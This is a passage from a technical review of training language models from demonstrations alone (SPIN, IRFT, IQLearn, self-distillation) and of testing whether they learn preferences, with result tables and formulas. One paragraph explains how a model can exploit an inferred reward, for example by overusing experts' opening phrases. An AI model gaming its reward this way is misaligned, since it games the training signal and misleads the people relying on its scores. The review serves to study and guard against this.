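| Method | Total epochs | Times the model generated new samples | Average |
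|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 59.48 |
| SPIN | 2 | 1 | 60.32 |
| IRFT | 2 | 5 | 60.71 |
| IRFT | 2 | 8 | 59.85 |
| SPIN | 4 | 2 | 61.02 |
| IRFT | 4 | 10 | 61.03 |
| IRFT | 4 | 16 | 60.25 |

IRFT's best score is 0.01 points above SPIN's. With Pythia-1.4B, every method finished within half a point of the starting score. The Zephyr comparison also lacks a baseline with further SFT. Li and colleagues omitted it because Chen and colleagues had found that more SFT would harm this model, a finding that later results contradict. The paper's evidence for reward learning therefore comes mainly from RFT on one small model.

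### Learning the reward with a classifier

Sun points out that generating answers is simpler for language models than acting is for robots, because every action has a known effect, which is to add a token to the text. A team can sample as many answers as it likes and lacks only a reward for them.

A classifier that separates demonstrations from the model's samples, as in SPACE, can provide a reward. Its ideal output is $D=p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+\pi)$, so $\log D-\log(1-D)$ equals $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi)$ and can serve as the reward. If an answer has an 80% chance of being a demonstration, its reward is $\log 4\approx1.39$.

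Training on this reward minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$, the reverse of the divergence that SFT minimises. Sun calls this divergence mode-seeking because minimising it tends to concentrate the model on some of the experts' typical answers rather than covering all of them. But both divergences have the same optimum, so the choice between them matters only when the model cannot fit the data or training stops early.

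Classifier-based training is also unstable. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) tested GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), a well-known method of this type. With Google's T5 models, GAIL worked only when it started from an SFT checkpoint, and with PaLM 2 it was very hard to stabilise.

### Learning the reward without sampling

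Wulfmeier and colleagues had more success with IQLearn, which they adapted to learn from the demonstrations alone. Their derivation is similar to the account of SFT as implicit reward learning given earlier, but it uses the $\chi^2$ divergence and keeps the value terms.

Let $z_j$ be the logit of the demonstrated token at position $j$, and let $V_j$ be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all logits there. The token's log-probability is $z_j-V_j$. IQLearn's loss for the token is

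$$-(z_j-V_j)+\lambda\,(z_j-\gamma V_{j+1})^2.$$

The first part is the SFT loss. In the second part, $V_{j+1}$ acts as the value of the text so far (the reward still to come), and $\gamma$ discounts it. The difference $z_j-\gamma V_{j+1}$ is the implied reward for choosing the token, and the loss penalises its square. If $z_j=6$, $V_j=6.5$, $V_{j+1}=5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the SFT loss is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1.

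Adding the same constant to every logit at one position does not change any probability, so SFT leaves the overall level of the logits undetermined. IQLearn stores the state values in that level and therefore needs no second network. Its penalty links each token to the next position, whereas SFT treats each prediction separately. Setting the penalty's weight $\lambda$ to 0 gives SFT.

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model on summaries, school mathematics and translation. IQLearn scored slightly higher than SFT and gave clearly more varied answers. It avoided the overfitting that SFT showed on small sets of summaries. With the largest T5 model, an SFT update took 1.03 seconds and an IQLearn update took 1.36 seconds. Generating a batch of samples would have added 1.82 seconds.

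The related Pearson loss described earlier did slightly worse than SFT, but that experiment used larger models, a reference model in the loss, and a judge to compare open-ended answers. IQLearn's gains on tasks with reference answers may not carry over to that setting.

To test whether the rewards were informative, Wulfmeier and colleagues used them to score new answers from the model and compared the rankings with standard quality measures. For this test, they found that IQLearn gave consistent results only when some sampled answers were added to its training.

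| Task | Measure of quality | Rank correlation, IQLearn | Rank correlation, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| English–German translation | Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The overlap measures give higher scores to answers that more closely resemble a reference answer. IQLearn therefore learned a reward that identified answers resembling the demonstrations but poorly distinguished right answers from wrong ones in mathematics.

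### Does imitation need sampling at all?

The traditional argument for inverse reinforcement learning is about compounding errors. SFT trains a model to continue correct text. When the model makes a mistake in use, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. Zeng and colleagues cite a classic result that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

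Newer work shows that SFT's guarantees need not worsen with sequence length if training minimises the loss exactly. Training real networks doesn't reach the exact minimum, and nobody has established how much that changes the result.

Wulfmeier and colleagues found that adding sampled answers to IQLearn's training increased variety but barely improved accuracy. They suggest that a language model cannot undo a mistake by choosing a better token later, because the wrong one stays in the text. SequenceMatch, a related method by Cundy and Ermon, gives the model a token that deletes the previous one. Current reasoning models can correct themselves in the text they write, which may make training on their own mistakes more useful than it was for the models in these experiments.

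### What an explicit reward buys and costs

A separate reward model can score answers that no expert has seen. A team could use it to choose the best of several answers, filter new training data, or continue training on prompts without demonstrations. The team could also fit one reward to both demonstrations and a small number of preference labels. Zeng and colleagues describe a framework for this called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback.

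The time and memory required are close to those of RLHF. Li and colleagues estimate that RFT takes as long as two SFT runs plus the time to generate answers, and that it needs memory for two models. IRFT takes as long as one SFT run plus generation, but does not produce a separate reward model.

A language model can also exploit an explicit reward, for example by overusing the experts' usual opening phrase if the reward includes a bonus for it. Repeating the full cycle offers some protection, because the model's next samples will also contain the phrase and the reward for it will fall. This protection is missing when the cycle is run only once, as in the RFT experiments. A team that trains on a fixed inferred reward should have people read the highest-scoring answers before it trusts the scores.

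### Using the model as its own teacher

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) argues that inverse reinforcement learning has been limited in practice because recovering a reward usually requires strong assumptions about its form. Its method avoids a reward model by using the language model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt.

Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), uses one model in two roles. The student receives only the prompt. The teacher also receives the demonstration, with an instruction to answer in its own way. Training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's:

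1. Sample an answer $y$ from the student.
2. Run the teacher over the same answer and record its probabilities for every possible next token at each position.
3. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, then continue with the next prompt.

The implied reward comes from the closed form for RLHF. If $\pi_k$ is the current model and $\pi^*$ the best next one, then $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_k)$ plus a constant. The best next model is unknown, so Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the current model with the demonstration $c$ in its prompt is a good approximation. Dropping the scale and the constant leaves

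$$r(x,y,c)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}=\sum_j\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c,y_{<j})}{\pi_k(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}.$$

The reward is positive for tokens that the demonstration makes more likely. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.2 under the student gets a reward of $\log3\approx1.10$, while one with a probability of 0.05 under the teacher and 0.2 under the student gets −1.39. Every token of the student's answer gets its own reward, even though no expert wrote that answer.

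A policy gradient on this reward minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c))$. Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so the derivation explains the idea behind the method but does not exactly match the final algorithm.

They checked the main assumption on ToolAlpaca, a dataset of requests that a model must turn into calls to software tools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the requests by itself and 100% with the relevant demonstration in its prompt. The 100% is unsurprising because the demonstration contains the answer, but the reasoning was also sound in all 50 answers they read. The teacher stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

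### Learning new skills without forgetting old ones

In tests on tool use, chemistry questions and medical questions, models trained with SDFT learned each task better than models trained with SFT and lost much less of their general ability. Shenfeld and colleagues measured general ability with six benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and IFEval. Dynamic Fine-Tuning caused less forgetting than SFT but more than SDFT. When one model learned the three tasks in sequence, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with SFT it lost each skill soon after moving to the next task.

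They also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, after the end of its training data.

| Training | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. SDFT did much better on such questions, which suggests that the model could use the facts and had not just memorised the answers. The teacher's prompt can also contain passages of text, so SDFT may have had more information than SFT.

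SDFT's advantage was especially large for a reasoning model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B Think on medical answers that included no reasoning. SFT cut its average answer from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, answers averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

Sampling was needed for the full improvement, since training the student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT. SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took about four times as long.

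SDFT also depends on how well a model learns from examples in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", even though their own prompts contained no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

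### Self-distillation and lost variety

Within months, critics showed that self-distillation can make a model's answers less varied. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derived the ideal student for a fixed teacher $\pi_0$. Without an extra KL penalty, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

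The expression in the exponent is the average implied reward, and it can differ between two correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time, by method B 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. With a demonstration of A in its prompt, it uses A 85% of the time and B 10%. With a demonstration of B, it uses A 45% of the time and B 50%, so the demonstrations determine what the student learns.

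| Demonstrations | Student uses A | Student uses B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |
| The model's own correct answers (three-quarters use A) | 78% | 16% | 4.8 |
| Expert answers, half using each method | 69% | 25% | 2.8 |
| Expert answers, all using A | 85% | 10% | 8.5 |

Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct answer equally would leave the ideal ratio at 3. When the demonstrations are the model's own successes, most of them use the common method, so training on them makes it more common. Repeated training can strengthen the effect.

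Nicolicioiu and colleagues observed this on the task of finding a path through a graph with several valid routes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with either GRPO or self-distillation on its own correct answers. The self-distilled model often gave the right answer on its first attempt, but further attempts solved few additional problems. It failed completely on a harder test with some easy routes removed.

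*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review by Robert and Qader (2026), reports that in the same study, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The self-distilled model was less certain about individual tokens than the GRPO model, yet its solutions were less varied. Counting distinct solutions, or problems solved over several attempts, is therefore a better way to measure variety than token-level uncertainty.

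Shenfeld and colleagues had already looked for this problem and not found it, as SDFT kept its lead over SFT and the original model with up to 128 attempts per problem. But they used fixed demonstrations from datasets, which do not become more uniform as the model does, and the critics compared self-distillation with reinforcement learning rather than with SFT. One precaution the formula suggests for a team with expert demonstrations is to include several good approaches to the same kind of prompt.

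### What to put in the teacher's prompt

According to Robert and Qader, Kaur and colleagues found that self-distillation lowered the mathematics scores of reasoning models by up to 17%. Because the teacher already had the answer, it gave low probabilities to words that express hesitation, such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student learned to stop reconsidering its work. Giving the teacher the answer did help ordinary instruction-tuned models.

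This appears to conflict with the OLMo result, but the tasks were different, and the medical demonstrations contained no worked reasoning for the teacher to follow. Robert and Qader report that a bare answer tends to change a model little, while a full solution changes it more and in less predictable ways. They conclude that extra information helps only when the student could work it out for itself at inference time.

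In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the teacher's prompt by training three sizes of Qwen3 on 29,434 mathematics problems and changing only the extra information the teacher received. The scores are averages over three competition benchmarks, using the best checkpoint for each.

| Extra information for the teacher | Average length in tokens | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
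|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Name of a useful method | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| General way to view the problem | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category of problem | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | – | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

Short hints worked better than full solutions for the 4B and 8B models but not for the smallest model. Three repeated runs confirmed this advantage for two types of hint, the general view and the category. The differences are only one or two points, on small benchmarks. A much larger model wrote the hints, which would violate a strict reading of "instruction data only", but hints from Qwen3-8B also worked better than full solutions for both larger models.

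Naming the category worked about as well as giving the whole solution, which is more surprising. If 18 tokens can replace a demonstration, most of the gain probably comes from something else. The teacher, unlike the student, also used Qwen3's extended thinking format, so the student may have been learning mainly from the model's own thinking mode. A team trying self-distillation should include a run in which the teacher receives no demonstration, or one from an unrelated prompt.

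Researchers also disagree about whether self-distillation causes more forgetting than GRPO. Robert and Qader describe one study in which self-distillation learned a series of tasks quickly and then collapsed, while GRPO retained more. In another, by Hübotter and colleagues, self-distillation forgot less than GRPO. Robert and Qader think self-distillation probably falls between SFT and GRPO, but treat the question as open. They advise against using self-distillation in production without safeguards.

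### Skills or preferences?

Almost all of this research measures skills rather than preferences. Li and colleagues come closest to measuring preferences, because they used a reward model's scores and held-out pairs of replies, but their demonstrations were replies that people had already preferred over others. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured accuracy and overlap with reference answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested tasks with checkable answers, and their critics worked mostly on mathematics, science questions and puzzles.

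Among the self-distillation studies, the work closest to using preferences gives the teacher a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Robert and Qader report that rubrics kept answers varied but improved accuracy only a little, and that human-written rubrics worked much better than model-written ones. A rubric is an explicit statement of preferences, so using one adds a judgement that the demonstrations do not contain.

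Self-distillation may be poorly suited to teaching tone. SDFT prompts the teacher to "answer with a response of your own", which helps preserve the model's existing style. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, so its style reflects other people's earlier judgements. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to make large changes to how a model writes, such as teaching it to reason at length.

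A team can test this before training by putting demonstrations in the prompt, generating a few dozen answers, and asking the experts whether those answers have the qualities they want. If the teacher's answers are accurate but keep the model's old tone, self-distillation will train the student to use that tone too.

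## Testing whether the model has learned preferences

Most scores in the preceding sections come from tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. People don't necessarily prefer the answers of a model that improves on these tests, and can even prefer a model that has got worse at them. A team that trains on demonstrations needs to know which scores reflect preferences, and will probably need its own test.

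### What the common benchmarks measure

In five of the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the testing software picks from fixed options the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't write an answer. The sixth, GSM8K, requires a written answer, but the software checks only the final number. Chen, Malladi and colleagues argue in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that benchmarks of knowledge and logic largely miss qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

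| Measure | What it scores | Bearing on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard average | Knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics | Very little |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | Obedience to explicit requests, but not the quality of the answer |
| MT-Bench | A judge model's grades for 80 two-turn conversations | The judge's taste |
| AlpacaEval 2 | A judge model's choices between two answers | The judge's taste, with a correction for length |
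| Safety and refusal tests | Responses to harmful requests and to harmless ones that look similar | One preference, about where to draw the line |
| Human win rate | People's choices between two answers | Direct, but dependent on who the people are |

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length by fitting a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one factor. It then reports the win rate this model predicts for answers of equal length. Suppose quality adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning and extra length adds 0.6. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%, and the corrected one is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. The correction doesn't adjust for other features that may affect the judge's choices, such as bullet points or a confident tone.

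Safety tests need both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful ones. They also need enough prompts to give a precise estimate. LIMA's 80% rate of safe responses came from 30 prompts, so its true rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 90%.

### A test on held-out preference pairs

A more direct test uses preference pairs that play no part in training. The team's experts compare two answers to each of several hundred new prompts and mark the better one. The team then checks how often the model's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model, ranks the better answer higher. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define accuracy on a set of pairs $S$ as

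$$\text{acc}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)>\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)=\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The reference model should be the model as it was before the training under test. Every pair is then a tie at the start, and accuracy is 50%, so the score reflects only what training changed. The value of $\beta$ doesn't matter, since it multiplies both rewards.

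The table shows four invented pairs, starting with the reply to the professor. Each cell gives the log-probability of the better answer, then of the worse one.

| Pair | Before training | After training | Change | Implicit reward correct? | Likelihood correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −42, −38 | −38, −44 | +4, −6 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −120, −60 | −105, −58 | +15, +2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | −50, −70 | −45, −60 | +5, +10 | No | Yes |
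| 4 | −80, −75 | −74, −70 | +6, +5 | Yes | No |

The implicit reward ranks three of the four pairs correctly, an accuracy of 75%. The last column shows whether the trained model gives the better answer a higher probability, which it does for 50% of the pairs. Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider likelihood more important in practice, because a model generates text from its probabilities and not from the change in them. But a long answer almost always has a lower total probability than a short one, as in pair 2. The implicit reward is the better measure of what the model learned in a round of training.

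Length can also distort the implicit reward. SFT makes most fluent answers in the right format more likely, and a longer answer has more tokens whose probability can rise. If training adds 0.1 to the average log-probability per token, a 200-token answer gains 20 and a 50-token answer gains 5, regardless of content. Since labellers often prefer longer answers, this alone could lift accuracy above 50%. A team should therefore also score a rule that always picks the longer answer, and repeat the test on pairs of similar length.

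The choice of pairs determines whose preferences the test measures. For instance, UltraFeedback uses GPT-4's preferences and HH-RLHF uses people's. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. Implicit rewards may have the same bias, so taking both answers in a pair from the same source is safest.

Testing whether the model has learned preferences requires pairs of answers that an expert has judged, and demonstrations paired with the model's own samples can't replace them. At the minimum of SPIN's loss, the implicit reward measures only how much more common an answer is among demonstrations than among samples. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive this result for DPO in general in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. A model could therefore distinguish demonstrations from samples perfectly and still be unable to rank two answers as an expert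 would.

### Published results on ranking

Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking by likelihood in many open models. The table shows two of these models, each available after SFT and after a further DPO stage. It ranks responses by average log-probability per token, which reduces the effect of their length.

| Model | HH-RLHF, SFT | HH-RLHF, SFT and DPO | AlpacaFarm, SFT | AlpacaFarm, SFT and DPO |
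|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 49.5% | 50.9% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Tülu 2 7B | 51.8% | 51.4% | 53.2% | 53.4% |

Each test used at most 1,000 pairs, so every figure has a standard error of at least 1.6 points and none of the differences means much. Fine-tuning other models on only the preferred answers did not raise accuracy significantly either.

DPO's loss compares the two answers directly, but it depends on how much the gap between them has changed, however large the gap was to begin with. This explains the DPO results, which might otherwise look surprising. If the reference model favours the worse answer by $c$ units of log-probability, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once its DPO loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For the reply to the professor, $c=4$ and $\beta=0.1$, so the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.513.

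Larger gaps are practically impossible to close. In one HH-RLHF pair, the better answer is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service and the worse one is "You're welcome." The reference model gave the short reply a log-probability 458 higher than the long one. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss on this pair would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ to reverse the ranking. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss was lowest.

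Implicit rewards do better. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained three models with DPO on each of three preference datasets. The implicit rewards were 71% to 82% accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and averaged 59% to 68% on other datasets. Separate reward models trained on the same pairs were about as accurate on the training dataset's held-out pairs and usually a few percentage points more accurate on other datasets.

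The evidence is less direct for models trained only on demonstrations. Li, Li and colleagues found that SFT on preferred replies left the rejected ones more likely, but they compared likelihoods, so length may explain part of the result. If a model ranks 60% of a team's own preference pairs correctly with length controlled for, it has probably learned something about preferences, since DPO often does no better on unfamiliar data.

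### Ranking well without writing well

A model can recognise good answers that it cannot produce. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a graph, where the better route visited every point once and returned to the start. The model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model generated no valid routes.

A model can also score poorly on this test even though it has learned preferences. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Accuracy was perfect on those replies but only about 2% on paraphrases of them, while separate reward models scored 100%. The implicit reward depends on the exact tokens, and making one word more likely takes probability away from alternatives, including synonyms. Accuracy fell much less on ordinary preference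 data. Still, a team with a poor score should have someone reword both answers in each pair and run the test again before concluding that the model learned nothing.

Because of these errors, a team also needs to compare the answers the model writes. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tracked likelihood-based ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO training. The two rose together at first, but once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

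### Style copied without substance

The best-known warning about win rates is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), written when many developers were training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters this way. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's judgements followed the same trends.

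Factual accuracy told a different story. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The models trained on broad data had instead learned its style. The share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and when ChatGPT used a list, the imitating model did so 81% of the time, up from 13%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitating model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT, but the content was wrong.

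Current base models know far more than LLaMA did, so the gap in facts should be smaller today. The weakness in judging has lasted longer. GPT-4o, for example, favoured the LIMA model's answers to mathematics problems although many were wrong. When this happens, the win rate rises while accuracy stays flat or falls. To detect it, a team needs experts to check the facts in a sample of answers, separately from choosing which answers they prefer.

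Imitation did transfer one kind of preference. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models produced less toxic text when trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because the models learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does.

### Length mistaken for quality

A model trained on long demonstrations may learn to write at length without learning what made them good. If so, its win rate drops sharply when the benchmark corrects for length.

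The held-out pairs can reveal the same problem. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. A model that always favours length scores 60% overall, which looks like a modest success. Splitting the pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer is better shows that the model gets 100% of the first group right and 0% of the second. A team should include plenty of pairs where the shorter answer is better, such as a simple question with a one-line reply that is better than an essay.

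### Answers that become alike

Fine-tuned models often give nearly the same answer every time, even to questions with many good answers. Researchers have usually blamed preference training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the training stage where this starts, using OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers to a prompt. Identical answers have a similarity of 1.

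After SFT, the average was already above 0.7 for most prompts. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only slightly. The prompts came from a collection known to produce similar answers, so answers to typical requests may be less similar.

SFT seems to bring out habits the model acquired in pre-training. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on LIMA's single-turn examples plus a small number of metaphors. One of the added examples compared time to a sandwich, but when asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48 of 100 samples. The model needed between five and seven copies of an unlikely metaphor to adopt it. When the added example used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of samples, depending on the topic.

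Given these results, a team that wants a house style the base model rarely produces should include several demonstrations of it, because one may have no effect. The team should then check whether the model has learned the style. A team that cares about variety should measure how similar the model's outputs are to each other before and after each stage. For tasks with correct answers, the share of problems solved within several attempts is more informative, as the research on self-distillation showed.

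### Good behaviour on familiar prompts only

A random split of the data puts near-copies of the training prompts into the test set, which hides any failure to generalise. Leaving whole categories out of training is better. A company training a support assistant could hold back all conversations about refunds, then compare the model's accuracy on those with its accuracy on new conversations about topics in the training data.

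Even a model trained on real preference labels can be much less accurate on a new dataset than on held-out pairs from its own. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. Its implicit reward was right on 72.9% of held-out Arena pairs but on only 52.4% of HH-RLHF pairs, which is close to chance. Part of this gap may arise because the two datasets' labellers wanted different things. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar gap in behaviour after training on near-copies of a test.

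### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose a new model beats the old one in 52% of comparisons, with no ties. If the models were equally good, the win rate over $n$ independent comparisons would have a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$. Chance produces a deviation of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so the 2-point lead is statistically significant if

$$1.96\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}\le 0.02,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n\ge\left(\frac{0.98}{0.02}\right)^2=2{,}401.$$

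This number is still too small for planning a test. If the true win rate is 52%, the measured rate falls below 52% about half the time, and the test then misses a real improvement. To detect the improvement 80% of the time, the team must replace 1.96 with 2.80, which roughly doubles the number needed.

| True win rate | Comparisons for a result of this size to be significant | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it |
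|---|---|---|
| 55% | 385 | 785 |
| 53% | 1,068 | 2,181 |
| 52% | 2,401 | about 4,900 |
| 51% | 9,604 | about 19,600 |

If judges call 30% of comparisons a tie, and each tie counts as half a win, the required number of comparisons falls by about 30%. Comparing each model with a third one, as AlpacaEval 2 does, adds noise because both win rates are uncertain. PoFT has a win rate of 6.0% and SFT has 4.9%, each on 805 prompts. The difference of 1.1 points has a standard error of about 1.1 if the two results are independent.

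Several judgements of the same prompt do not count as separate comparisons. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), assessors made 450 judgements on 150 prompts and found a clear advantage for SFT on curated answers over the baseline. Adding preference pairs improved results further, but the gain was statistically inconclusive. With 150 prompts and no ties, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of about 61%, so it would usually miss a smaller benefit.

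A judge model makes thousands of comparisons affordable, but more comparisons do not remove its biases. A team can have experts label a few hundred of the same pairs and check how often the judge agrees with them, particularly when the better answer is shorter or plainer.

Many of the gains reported for methods that use only demonstrations are about one point on an average of benchmarks. These averages are less noisy than win rates because they pool thousands of questions. Discriminative Fine-Tuning led SFT by 1.05 points on an average of seven tests, and the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.7 points if the two models' errors are independent, or smaller if they tend to miss the same questions. But a different random seed in training can also shift the score, and adding test questions doesn't reduce that variation. Before a team changes its method for a one-point gain, it should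 train both versions with several seeds to see whether the gain persists.

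## Comparing one stage with two

A fair comparison of one stage with two would keep the base model, prompts, demonstrations and amount of training the same, and change only whether the model also learns from judgements. Published comparisons usually change several of these at once. The second stage often adds new prompts and answers as well as labels, and the SFT stage before it may use poor settings. The result also depends on whether the test measures knowledge or uses a judge to choose the better answer.

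### SPIN and Zephyr's DPO stage

Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with DPO, both starting from Zephyr-7B-sft-full. SPIN used 50,000 UltraChat prompts, with the model's own answers as negatives. The DPO model, Zephyr-7B-beta, was trained on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs judged by GPT-4. The table gives the Open LLM Leaderboard average and the two tests that changed most.

| Training | Average of six tests | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
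|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| DPO | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 |

SPIN overtook DPO in its second round and finished 1.85 points ahead, with half of that lead coming from GSM8K. It also trained for much longer, as its four rounds covered 700,000 pairs counting repeats, 11 times the size of the DPO dataset. Adding DPO after SPIN helped further, although the last row contains an error somewhere, because its six scores average 64.74, which doesn't match the reported average.

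None of the six tests measures which answer people prefer. Fan and colleagues tested the same two Zephyr models on a wider set of metrics, alongside an SFT model they trained on UltraChat.

| Model | Leaderboard average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-sft-full | 58.17 | 6.30 | 3.9% |
| Their own SFT model | 63.26 | 6.35 | 4.0% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 62.62 | 7.11 | 19.0% |
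| Their own SFT, then DPO | 65.18 | 6.84 | 25.1% |

Better SFT settings raised the leaderboard score more than Zephyr's DPO stage did, but they barely raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, which DPO multiplied by about five. SPIN's lead over DPO on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that SPIN can replace preference training.

MT-Bench, the only judged test with scores for both methods, doesn't settle the question either. SPIN gained 0.84 points over three rounds in Chen and colleagues' tests, and DPO gained 0.81 in Fan and colleagues'. But the starting model scored 5.94 in one paper and 6.30 in the other, a difference nearly half as large as either gain.

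### How much depends on the SFT stage

Guo and colleagues compared Discriminative Fine-Tuning with several two-stage pipelines on Mistral-7B. The pipelines used either UltraChat or the winning answers from UltraFeedback for the SFT stage, and UltraFeedback pairs for the second stage.

| First stage | Second stage | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat | DPO | 30.55 | 53.15 | 39.93 | 57.67 |
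| SFT on UltraChat | SimPO | 33.36 | 50.67 | 40.48 | 57.86 |
| SFT on UltraChat | KTO | 40.49 | 56.65 | 43.62 | 61.01 |
| SFT on winning answers | None | 45.26 | 50.04 | 49.72 | 61.79 |
| SFT on winning answers | SimPO | 44.12 | 59.36 | 43.81 | 62.06 |
| SFT on winning answers | DPO | 47.54 | 55.67 | 47.69 | 62.98 |
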